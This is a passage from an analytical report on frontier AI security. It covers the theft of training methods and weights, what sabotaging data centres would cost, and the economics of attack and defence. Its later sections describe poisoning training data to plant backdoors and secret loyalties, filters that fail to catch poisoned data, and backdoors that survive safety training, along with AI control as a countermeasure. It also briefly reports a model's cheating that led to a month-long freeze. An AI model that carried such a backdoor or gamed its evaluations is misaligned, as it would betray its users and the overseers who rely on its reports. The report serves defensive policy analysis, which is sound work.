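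An intruder who took over Chen's account would get the recipe in the first case and a summary in the others. But Chen waits longer for a less complete answer each time, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that strict separation was effective and expensive. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified the expense and the restrictions on staff, which at the top levels include limits on where they may travel and even live.

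A company can choose different security levels for different assets. In RAND's example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks a thief is more likely to want the weights.

### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting methods first

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for nearly the opposite order in 2024. In his view, stealing GPT-4's weights would have helped China little, because the models that could decide a military contest didn't exist yet. But laboratories were already developing the methods for building them, such as new forms of reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and a thief could use those methods in every later training run. He concluded that methods needed protection from states years before weights did.

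Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithmic progress makes the same computing power about 3.2 times as effective each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having a cluster 10 times larger, and a four-year lead to one 100 times larger. He contrasted this with US export controls, which he thought might triple the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories. About a year's worth of leaked methods would offset that increase.

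He also thought laboratories could keep such secrets if they tried. Many people may know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but he estimated that only dozens at each laboratory need the key details. That is few enough for a company to vet and monitor. Quantitative trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour.

The argument about timing was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Current models can find serious software flaws, so their weights are already worth stealing, and a laboratory can no longer put off securing them. The argument about methods still holds, because anything a laboratory invents this year may go into more powerful models next year.

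Aschenbrenner also predicted that US laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation, which reveals little about how a model's maker trained it. But passing on a method in conversation leaves much less evidence than sending millions of requests from fake accounts.

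### Whether rivals would get the ideas anyway

Secrecy has little value if ideas spread anyway. Until a few years ago, most of the important ideas did spread, because their inventors published them. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both of which were described in freely available papers.

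That record ends in 2023, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. But people still change jobs. US prosecutors have charged a Google employee with copying AI files, but a researcher who joins a competitor can bring years of experience without copying anything. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs.

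Rivals also reach the same results independently. On the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed, the ten best models of late 2025, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the gap was between four and five months of progress. This suggests that a secret method seldom keeps its owner far ahead for long, though it doesn't prove that the companies knew the same methods, because a company with weaker methods can make up for them with more chips or better data.

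Stealing a method is still worth something, because methods take time to spread or be rediscovered. Suppose a method cuts the cost of training by three-quarters, and a rival without it would spend $2 billion a year. If the rival would have found the method in six months, stealing it saves at most $750 million. If finding it would have taken three years, stealing it saves up to $4.5 billion. RAND calls this delay the insight's shelf life and says it can range from weeks to years.

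Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of an unpublished result that stayed valuable for a long time. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist made the same measurement, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check it against. The German programme turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. The case shows that a capable rival doesn't always rediscover a result in time, though it can't show how often that happens.

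Training methods and unpublished results may now be losing their value faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that finding better algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early. Laboratories with strong models would then produce more insights worth stealing, and their rivals would need less time to find the same insights themselves.

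### Results that laboratories keep secret

A laboratory's models can also produce discoveries unrelated to training. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

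The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to a single product won't remove them. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or disclosed whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

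Laboratories do publish other cryptographic research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic also published work that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, but that work did not produce a practical break either. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on today, which is presumably why the companies are keeping them secret.

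The value of unpublished findings about encryption to a thief depends on their details. If the findings lead to a practical attack, an intelligence service that already intercepts encrypted communications could read some of them. If they only weaken an assumption the encryption relies on, the service would have a promising place to start its own research. Even the name of an affected algorithm would narrow the search.

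The secret will lose value as organisations switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Google is aiming for 2029 and that US federal agencies have until 2030. A thief with a practical attack would therefore have several years to use it against the slower organisations. Even after an organisation switched, the thief could still decrypt messages recorded beforehand.

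Somebody else may find the weaknesses sooner. The two companies found weaknesses independently, though they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. In their statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in this argument, since they oppose restrictions on their cryptographic work. But their announcement makes rediscovery more likely, because rivals now know that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

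### How much of this value is in the cluster

A training cluster is the obvious place to steal weights, and an intruder there could also copy the training code, its settings and the records of each run. For a long and complicated pipeline, these files are worth much more than anything an employee could recall from memory. But the code is also in the company's shared repositories, so a thief who wants only the methods would probably find it easier to target an employee or an employee's account.

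The cluster matters more for discovering insights than for storing them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some improvements look modest in small experiments and turn out to be valuable only at large scale. A laboratory with few chips may be unable to find out which of its ideas are like this, however good its researchers are, while the owner of a frontier cluster can test them. The answer could be the most useful thing for a rival short of chips to steal, and anyone who has seen the results can pass it on in a sentence.

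Secret discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses are also easy to carry away once someone has written them down. But a thief who steals the model that made them could use it to look for more, instead of getting only the ones in the write-up. The companies seem to have recognised this, because they tightened security around their most capable models as well as restricting access to the findings.

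## Hardware and training runs: what sabotage would cost

A saboteur can harm a training cluster's owner by cutting the power or slipping corrupted examples into the training data. This doesn't require stealing anything, or having the chips and engineers that a thief needs to run stolen weights. When a cluster stops, most of the cost comes from expensive machinery standing idle. The cost of a corrupted run that keeps going depends mainly on how long the owner takes to notice.

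### What an idle site loses

Colossus 2 in Memphis has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest known site. It can draw 1,246 megawatts for computing hardware, according to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to its estimates. The estimate was 946 megawatts until 27 November 2026. The site's accelerators include about 475,000 NVIDIA B300s, and Epoch AI estimates its total cost at $47.2 billion.

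Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases that cost on an assumed $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. It applies the same rate to every site, although real costs vary with the hardware, negotiated prices and local wages.

Companies write off hardware over several years, counting it as losing value steadily until it is worth nothing. If a company writes off $30 billion of hardware over four years, the hardware loses about $20 million in value a day, whether or not it is used. Chips go out of date mainly because better ones arrive, so an idle month doesn't add a month to a chip's useful life. The last two columns below apply the $26 billion rate and a four-year write-off to four sites.

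| Site | Power for computing | Cost of whole site | Servers and networks | Loss per idle day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | $47.2 billion | $32.4 billion | $22 million |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | $27.0 billion | $18 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | $25.6 billion | $17.6 billion | $12 million |
| OpenAI Stargate UAE | 200 MW | $7.6 billion | $5.2 billion | $3.6 million |

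Rental prices suggest a higher figure. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports from a SpaceX filing that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2. The rent covers two sites and includes electricity, buildings and profit, so it isn't directly comparable with the $22 million. But Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with other users, so the two sites' total capacity is worth more than Anthropic pays.

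A six-month stoppage at Colossus 2 would waste about $4 billion of hardware value, but the lost time could hurt a laboratory more. The ten best models of late 2025 were at most four or five months of progress apart, so a laboratory that trained only at the stopped site could fall from first place to last in that group before it restarted.

### Few suppliers and long waits

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Transformers convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages a site can use, and manufacturers build the largest ones to order.

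Many of these parts come mostly or only from China, and some have waiting lists of several years, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, calls this dependence a chokepoint and recommends that Western governments identify the affected parts and move their production elsewhere. The accelerators have a different bottleneck, since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

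Construction records give a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the first seven working buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. Building 16 had a roof by September 2025, about six months before its group's estimated start date in late March 2026. Some of the group's generators still looked incomplete in satellite images from February 2026.

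Colossus 2 was built faster because it began with an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a cluster of about 110,000 processors started less than eight months after land was first cleared in February 2025.

A company recovering from sabotage might take longer than these times. Builders can order chips, transformers and generators long before they clear the land, but a sabotaged company would need replacements at short notice. If it had another site under construction, it could take parts from there, which would shorten the wait but delay that site.

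The power supply is also hard to replace. Brookings notes that a new grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. Backup generators can often power a whole data centre, but Epoch AI finds that the largest sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. Some companies avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own electricity, as xAI did for Colossus 2 with gas turbines. When campaigners asked a court in May 2026 to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The company had an obvious reason to stress this, but a site that runs on its own turbines does depend on them much as other sites depend on the grid.

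Owners can't easily hide AI data centres. Researchers identify them in commercial satellite images by the cooling units, rows of generators and substations outside the buildings, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

### The Gladstone study

The best-known claims about sabotaging AI data centres come from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written by two brothers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, staff of leading AI laboratories, data centre builders, lawyers and export control experts. They also toured large data centres with former special forces operators to assess security.

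Perrigo, who read a redacted version of the paper before its release in April 2025, cites its claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. At the rates used above, such a site would have about 53 megawatts of computing hardware and would lose between $170 million and $340 million of hardware value, which is 8,500 to 17,000 times the cost of the attack. Colossus 2 is about 24 times larger, and the public version doesn't show whether the same attack would work on a site that large.

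The brothers also told Perrigo of two incidents. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. In the other, someone attacked a particular component at a similar site, which would have shut down the whole facility for months if the attack had worked. The study predicts that China would delay shipments of replacement parts after such an attack, especially if it thought the United States was close to building superintelligence.

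Outsiders can't check the most important of these claims. Gladstone blacked out the details of the $20,000 attack and randomised the length of the redactions so readers can't guess what they hide. It didn't name the companies in the two incidents or most of its sources. These are sensible precautions, but they also prevent engineers who run such sites from testing the figure. Gladstone also sells advice on the problem it describes. OpenAI told Perrigo that claims about its own security appeared outdated.

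Harris and Harris also claim that all the leading US laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They rely on interviews and public cases, such as phishing emails to OpenAI staff, the Google engineer accused of taking trade secrets, and a stolen Microsoft encryption key. Those cases show that Chinese hackers and recruits are interested in AI and cloud companies, but none shows that anyone took a frontier model's weights or damaged a training cluster.

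The general warning is more credible than the $20,000 figure. Brookings also worries about cheap attacks on cooling and power equipment. IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and warns of sabotage and of dependence on Chinese parts.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Iran openly attacked data centres in March 2026. Its drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The attacks were retaliation for a joint US-Israeli military campaign, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the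 largest cloud providers.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that the others keep running if one fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.

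AWS doesn't expect to give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027. Most customers in both countries had moved elsewhere by September, using backups if they had them.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard also claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports. The evidence for the March strikes is much better because AWS confirmed them.

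The Gulf sites were general cloud data centres, and Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was chosen for its alleged support of US military and intelligence operations, so the strikes don't show that anyone is targeting frontier training. But they show how long recovery can take, even for one of the world's richest companies. AWS announced the permanent losses 198 days after the first strikes, with the damaged sites still out of service. An outage of that length at Colossus 2 would waste about $4.4 billion of hardware value.

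Attacks could also come from people without state backing. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, finds that physical sabotage of existing or planned data centres is the most common threat in online hostility to AI. Most online threats are never carried out, but if Gladstone's estimate is even roughly right, money wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

### Frontier sites abroad

US companies are still building AI data centres in the Gulf. The Trump administration announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. Epoch AI lists the first 200 megawatts of OpenAI's Stargate UAE as operational on 1 December 2026, nine months after the drones hit AWS in the same country. A stoppage as long as the one at AWS would waste about $700 million of the site's hardware value.

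Brookings considers reinforced or underground buildings, jamming equipment and air defences as ways to protect such a site. All are expensive, and they may not stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply outside the fence. Even if a host government promises to respect a company's property, it can't guarantee that a third country won't bomb it.

Foreign sites also bring legal and political risks. The host government may be able to demand data or change how the site operates. If US companies come to depend on the site, the host can use that dependence as leverage in a dispute, and the United States may become committed to defending the site.

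Brookings doesn't oppose all foreign sites, but asks which kinds of work companies can safely do in which countries. Its distinction between training and serving customers suggests part of an answer. A data centre that answers customers' requests works better near them, because distance adds delay. Training doesn't need to be near customers, so a company has less reason to do it in a dangerous region. The remaining reasons are cheap energy, quick permits and Gulf investors' money.

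The Brookings paper sets out questions for a nine-month project and doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Google, which builds data centres, helps fund the project through its philanthropic arm.

Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres within their own borders, where distance shields them from many attackers. Distance offers much less protection against malware, a bribed technician or a supplier that delays a shipment.

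### Whether the owner can repair the site and resume

Sabotage that stops a training run only briefly does no lasting harm, because the owner can replace damaged machines and restart the run from a checkpoint. Large clusters suffer hardware failures every day, so their operators are well practised at recovery. In the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator cluster at $3 per accelerator-hour, a power failure destroys at most $300,000 of work if the company saves a checkpoint every hour. Each day of waiting for repairs then costs $7.2 million in computing time.

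If a stoppage is long, the owner needs somewhere else to train. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing hardware, and Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of that. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and both Colossus sites, so losing any one of them would slow its work without ending it. But other companies' clusters are rarely idle, so a laboratory that lost a site would have to take accelerators away from its own customers and researchers or outbid someone else for them.

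Moving a half-finished run to another site can also take extra engineering. New Carlisle appears to use Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Colossus 2 uses NVIDIA's, so software tuned for one site won't run on the other without changes.

Resuming a training run also requires a checkpoint that survived the attack. AWS customers whose data existed only in the damaged zones lost it, and a laboratory that kept every checkpoint at one site would face the same risk. Keeping copies at a second site avoids this but gives thieves another place from which to steal the weights.

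If an attack destroyed the accelerators at Colossus 2, replacing them would cost up to $32 billion, and the owner would have to compete for new ones with every other company building a cluster. If it damaged only power or cooling equipment, repairs might cost little, and nearly all the harm would come from the delay.

### Tampering that doesn't stop the run

A checkpoint is useful only if the owner knows that something has gone wrong, and some malware is designed to go unnoticed. In April 2026, researchers at SentinelLabs described Fast16, malware that introduced small errors into software for high-precision calculations. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* reports that the targets included software used for nuclear reactors, dam design and physics simulations. Fast16 is at least five years older than Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme.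 In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) says that a state almost certainly built it, probably the United States, and that the target was Iran.

On a computer infected with Fast16, an engineer's program would have run normally but given slightly wrong answers. A training run is also a very long calculation, and nobody knows in advance exactly what the answer should be.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two aims of tampering. Model sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. A subverted model may have a general political bias, or a backdoor that changes its behavior only when it meets a particular trigger. The most sophisticated form is a secret loyalty, in which the model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger.

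Sabotage is easier to detect than a backdoor, because developers test their models constantly and would notice a drop in performance. They can also find a general bias by asking enough political questions, but to find a backdoor, their tests would have to include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models couldn't yet act on a secret loyalty but might be able to soon.

A backdoor could be worth far more to an intelligence service than a stoppage. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario in which Chinese operatives poison the training data of a popular coding model in 2028. The model adds subtle flaws to software when it recognises an American organisation's code, at a rate low enough to look like ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and the developer takes nine months to discover the problem. By then, nobody can tell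 which software written in those months is safe. The method is appealing because the attacker compromises only one model and its users spread the damage.

Staff notice within minutes when a training run stops, but tampering is much harder to confirm. To check whether someone has altered a finished file, engineers compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with a trusted record. This doesn't work during training, because every update changes the weights and there is no correct version to compare them with. Repeating the run may not show whether someone tampered with it either, since small differences in timing and rounding can produce different weights even without interference.

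A company could in principle save a snapshot of the model after every update and let auditors check them. But each snapshot of the 2-trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes 2,000 gigabytes, so the snapshots from a run with 500,000 updates would fill a billion gigabytes. An auditor would also want the gradients, settings and data, which would take more storage.

Some kinds of tampering are easy to catch. If an attacker sets many weights to zero or adds random noise to them, the model's error jumps, which engineers can see by comparing checkpoints. Replacing a whole checkpoint with a poisoned one is more dangerous, but a company can guard against it by signing each checkpoint cryptographically. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about poisoned training data, because the resulting model comes out of the company's own training process and its checkpoints have valid signatures.

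### How little poisoned data is needed

An outsider can poison pre-training data without entering the company, because much of the data comes from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without state resources, placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get around some of the model's safeguards.

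Anthropic researchers measured how much poisoned data such an attack needs. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed in documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to the trigger, even though the larger models were trained on much more clean text.

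Banerjee and Aarne count about 287,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per weight gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest, so the poison would make up about one token in 42,000 for the smallest and one in 900,000 for the largest. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly flawed software.

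Banerjee and Aarne use the result to estimate how good a data filter would have to be. They assume a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 287,000 tokens to get past the filter would have to plant 287 million, or 250,000 documents, which is only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, 25,000 documents are enough.

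This calculation makes two large assumptions. The more important is that the number of documents stays constant for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment. The other is that the filter never removes clean text by mistake. If it removed 1% of the clean text, the company would lose a trillion tokens of useful data, which would discourage it from filtering more strictly.

Other experiments suggest that making models larger won't solve the problem. In tests of 24 models, larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. In tests of an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce.

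Phantom Transfer targets post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or a stolen account to change it. That access gives the attacker much more control, because someone inside can study the company's filters and design examples to pass them, while text planted on the internet may never reach the model. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully because they expect poisoned data to come from the public internet.

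### What Banerjee and Aarne propose

Companies would first protect the systems that hold the data and the model. They would require two people to approve changes to a dataset, keep tamper-proof records of those changes, and limit who knows how the data filters work. They would also plant known bad examples to test whether the filters still catch them. Engineers would then test the model's answers and look for suspicious patterns in its internal calculations, which can reveal backdoors that ordinary tests miss.

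Because all these checks can fail, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means using a model on the assumption that someone may have corrupted it. The operator watches what the model does, restricts it to narrow tasks and keeps it away from systems it could damage. The government could also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, so an attacker would have to corrupt more than one company's model.

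They propose that the US government take four steps: run exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' systems and private specialists try to poison their models, issue voluntary security guidance through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, set up a centre where companies and agencies share threat information, and start new research programmes. They doubt that companies will pay for enough of this work themselves. Unlike an outage, which costs a company revenue immediately, a backdoor may cost it nothing until somebody finds it.

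Banerjee and Aarne concede that states were unlikely to sabotage models as capable as those that existed when the paper appeared, because AI wasn't yet central to weapons and the United States and China weren't in an urgent race. This is less reassuring now that models can find serious software flaws. But the only real-world poisoning they describe is Pliny's, and they cite no case of a state planting a backdoor in a frontier model.

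If a company found such a backdoor, its saved checkpoints might not help much. Suppose an intruder starts altering the data on day 20 of a 90-day, $650 million run, and the company discovers this after the run ends. It can return to the day 20 checkpoint, but it loses 70 days of training, worth about $500 million. If it can't tell when the tampering began, or if poisoned data was spread throughout the dataset from the start, it has to repeat the whole run. Extra training may not repair the model, because in an earlier Anthropic experiment with deliberately backdoored models, the backdoors survived safety training.

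The company would also have to check any later models that had learned from the corrupted one, because laboratories increasingly train new models on text generated by older ones. Researchers have found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through training data that appears unrelated to that trait, provided that both started from the same base model.

Even searching for a fault can cause a long delay. Mythos Preview's cheating led to Anthropic's month-long freeze, although no attacker was involved. A saboteur who could persuade a laboratory that its data might be poisoned could cause a similar delay without poisoning anything.

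## Why states attack, and how concentration changes the calculation

The contents of a frontier training cluster may be worth billions of dollars to a rival, but an attack also costs money and may fail. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is what the operation costs, then on average the attack pays when

p × V > C

### Two targets for the same attacker

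The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an operation costs $100 million, which is ten times the budget of RAND's OC4 attacker and a tenth of the OC5 attacker's. An ordinary data centre holds material worth $200 million to the attacker, and the chance of stealing it is 30%. The average return is $60 million, so the attacker loses $40 million on average. A training site is better defended, which cuts the chance of success to 5%, but its contents are worth $5 billion. The average return is $250 million, so the attacker gains $150 million on average despite the much lower chance of success.

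Dividing C by V gives the chance of success at which an attacker breaks even.

| Cost of the operation | Ordinary site worth $200 million | Training site worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| $100 million | 50% | 2% |
| $1 billion | Never pays | 20% |

An operation on the scale of OC5 makes no sense against the ordinary site, but it is worthwhile against the training site if its chance of success is better than one in five. To deter an attacker with $100 million to spend, the ordinary site's defences have to stop half of all attempts, while the training site's have to stop 98%.

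Concentration matters because one operation can reach everything. Suppose 25 ordinary sites each hold different material worth $200 million. Together, their material is worth as much as the training site's, but an attacker would have to pay for 25 operations to get it all, and each would lose money on average.

Weights are an extreme case, because a fraction of them is nearly useless. If a company could split the weights evenly across three sites, and a thief had an independent 30% chance of stealing each part, the thief would get the whole model less than 3% of the time. But the parts must constantly exchange results during training, so the company can't separate them until the run ends.

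Governments don't calculate this precisely, and nobody can put an exact value on a military advantage. C should also include the consequences of getting caught, such as sanctions or retaliation. V also depends on the attacker, since a criminal gang has less use for a stolen model than a state whose laboratories are trying to catch up. Even large intelligence services have a limited number of skilled people, so they may pass over a worthwhile attack because another target offers more.

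### What a company should spend on defence

The owner has a similar calculation to make. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company's net benefit is

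[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of S. The first is S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. The second is S = v^(αz + 1). For both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it is often much less. In the first family with β = 1, the maximum is 25%.

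In the second family, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company does best by spending nothing extra on it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with L at $400,000, this happens when v is above about 0.7. Spending nothing extra is also best when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe enough. A company that thinks a top-priority state operation would almost certainly succeed could use the same reasoning to ignore that threat.

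According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% limit to many other functions, while Willemson and Hausken found cases in which it fails. Gordon and Loeb also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses from their model. They assume a company cares only about the average outcome, and a company that fears ruin should spend more. Their result is therefore better for describing a company's incentives than for setting a country's security budget.

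### When the country loses more than the company

A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling the model. It may lose customers to a rival and pay for an investigation, but much of the harm falls on others. A foreign intelligence service might use the model to break into banks and hospitals, or the company's home government might lose a military lead that took years to build.

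Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion. The chance that a state tries in a given year is 25%, and the chance that the attempt succeeds is 40%, so the expected loss is $200 million. Suppose also that S belongs to the first family with β = 1, and that the first $50 million of security halves the chance of success. In millions of dollars, the best amount to spend is

√(50 × expected loss) − 50

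For the company, this comes to $50 million, which lowers the chance of success to 20%.

Now suppose the theft would cost the rest of the country another $16 billion. The company's calculation stays the same, because it doesn't bear that loss. But the expected loss to everyone is $1.8 billion, and the best amount to spend rises to $250 million, which would lower the theft's chance of success to just under 7%.

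With $50 million of security, the spending and the remaining expected loss total $950 million a year. With $250 million, they total $550 million. The company's choice therefore costs the country $400 million a year, although the company has made no mistake. Even at the 37% limit, the company would spend no more than $74 million.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private companies can be led to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity when outsiders bear some of the losses. This is the main economic reason to treat a laboratory's security as a national matter. A government can correct this by paying for some of the protection, requiring it by law, or making the company liable for more of the damage.

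Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, whereas a state can weigh up the defences before deciding whether to attack. If the prize is worth $5 billion to the attacker, a $100 million operation with just under a 7% chance of success still has an expected return of about $333 million. The extra security would deter the attack only if it also raised the attacker's costs above $333 million, for example by requiring a long operation with several recruits. A defence that makes attacks slow and expensive can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't stop every attempt.

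### What states want

One motive for states is to catch up in AI. The security company CrowdStrike links Chinese hacking of technology firms to Beijing's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, according to Coin Insider's *Beijing-Linked Hackers Stole AI Capabilities From Tech Firms in Year-Long Campaign*. CrowdStrike calls AI capabilities the most valuable target for these groups and expects the campaigns to continue for at least another year, partly because of sanctions and the separation of the US and Chinese economies.

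Michael Kratsios's April memo on distillation also describes a commercial motive. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Stolen weights would serve the same purpose better, provided the thief had chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

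Armed forces and intelligence services have their own reasons to want a rival's model. They could use it for hacking or, if the rival's military relies on it, study the weights privately to find inputs that make it fail. In a war, they might prefer to disable the hardware. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) think US data centres could be vulnerable to physical strikes and hacking, and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it lost.

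A government may also attack a data centre to put pressure on another country. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was showing its neighbours how much a direct conflict would hurt them. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the March strikes on Amazon's sites were deliberate and meant to create doubt about the UAE's AI projects, but failed to do so. An attacker with this motive needs a building that is expensive, easy to find and important to the other government, and doesn't need to know what is being trained there.

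### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that can't catch up might try to stop its rival instead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would do this if a rival came close to building superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

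Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the argument against its critics. They think a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, possibly even by undermining nuclear deterrence. Other countries couldn't rely on its promise not to, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. Either way, they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

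States also have the means to attack, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Frontier data centres are so large and produce so much heat that a company can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for AI hardware is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to turn this danger into an orderly system of threats. States would tell one another which activities might provoke sabotage, such as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They would also respond in increasingly severe steps and work towards inspections of data centres.

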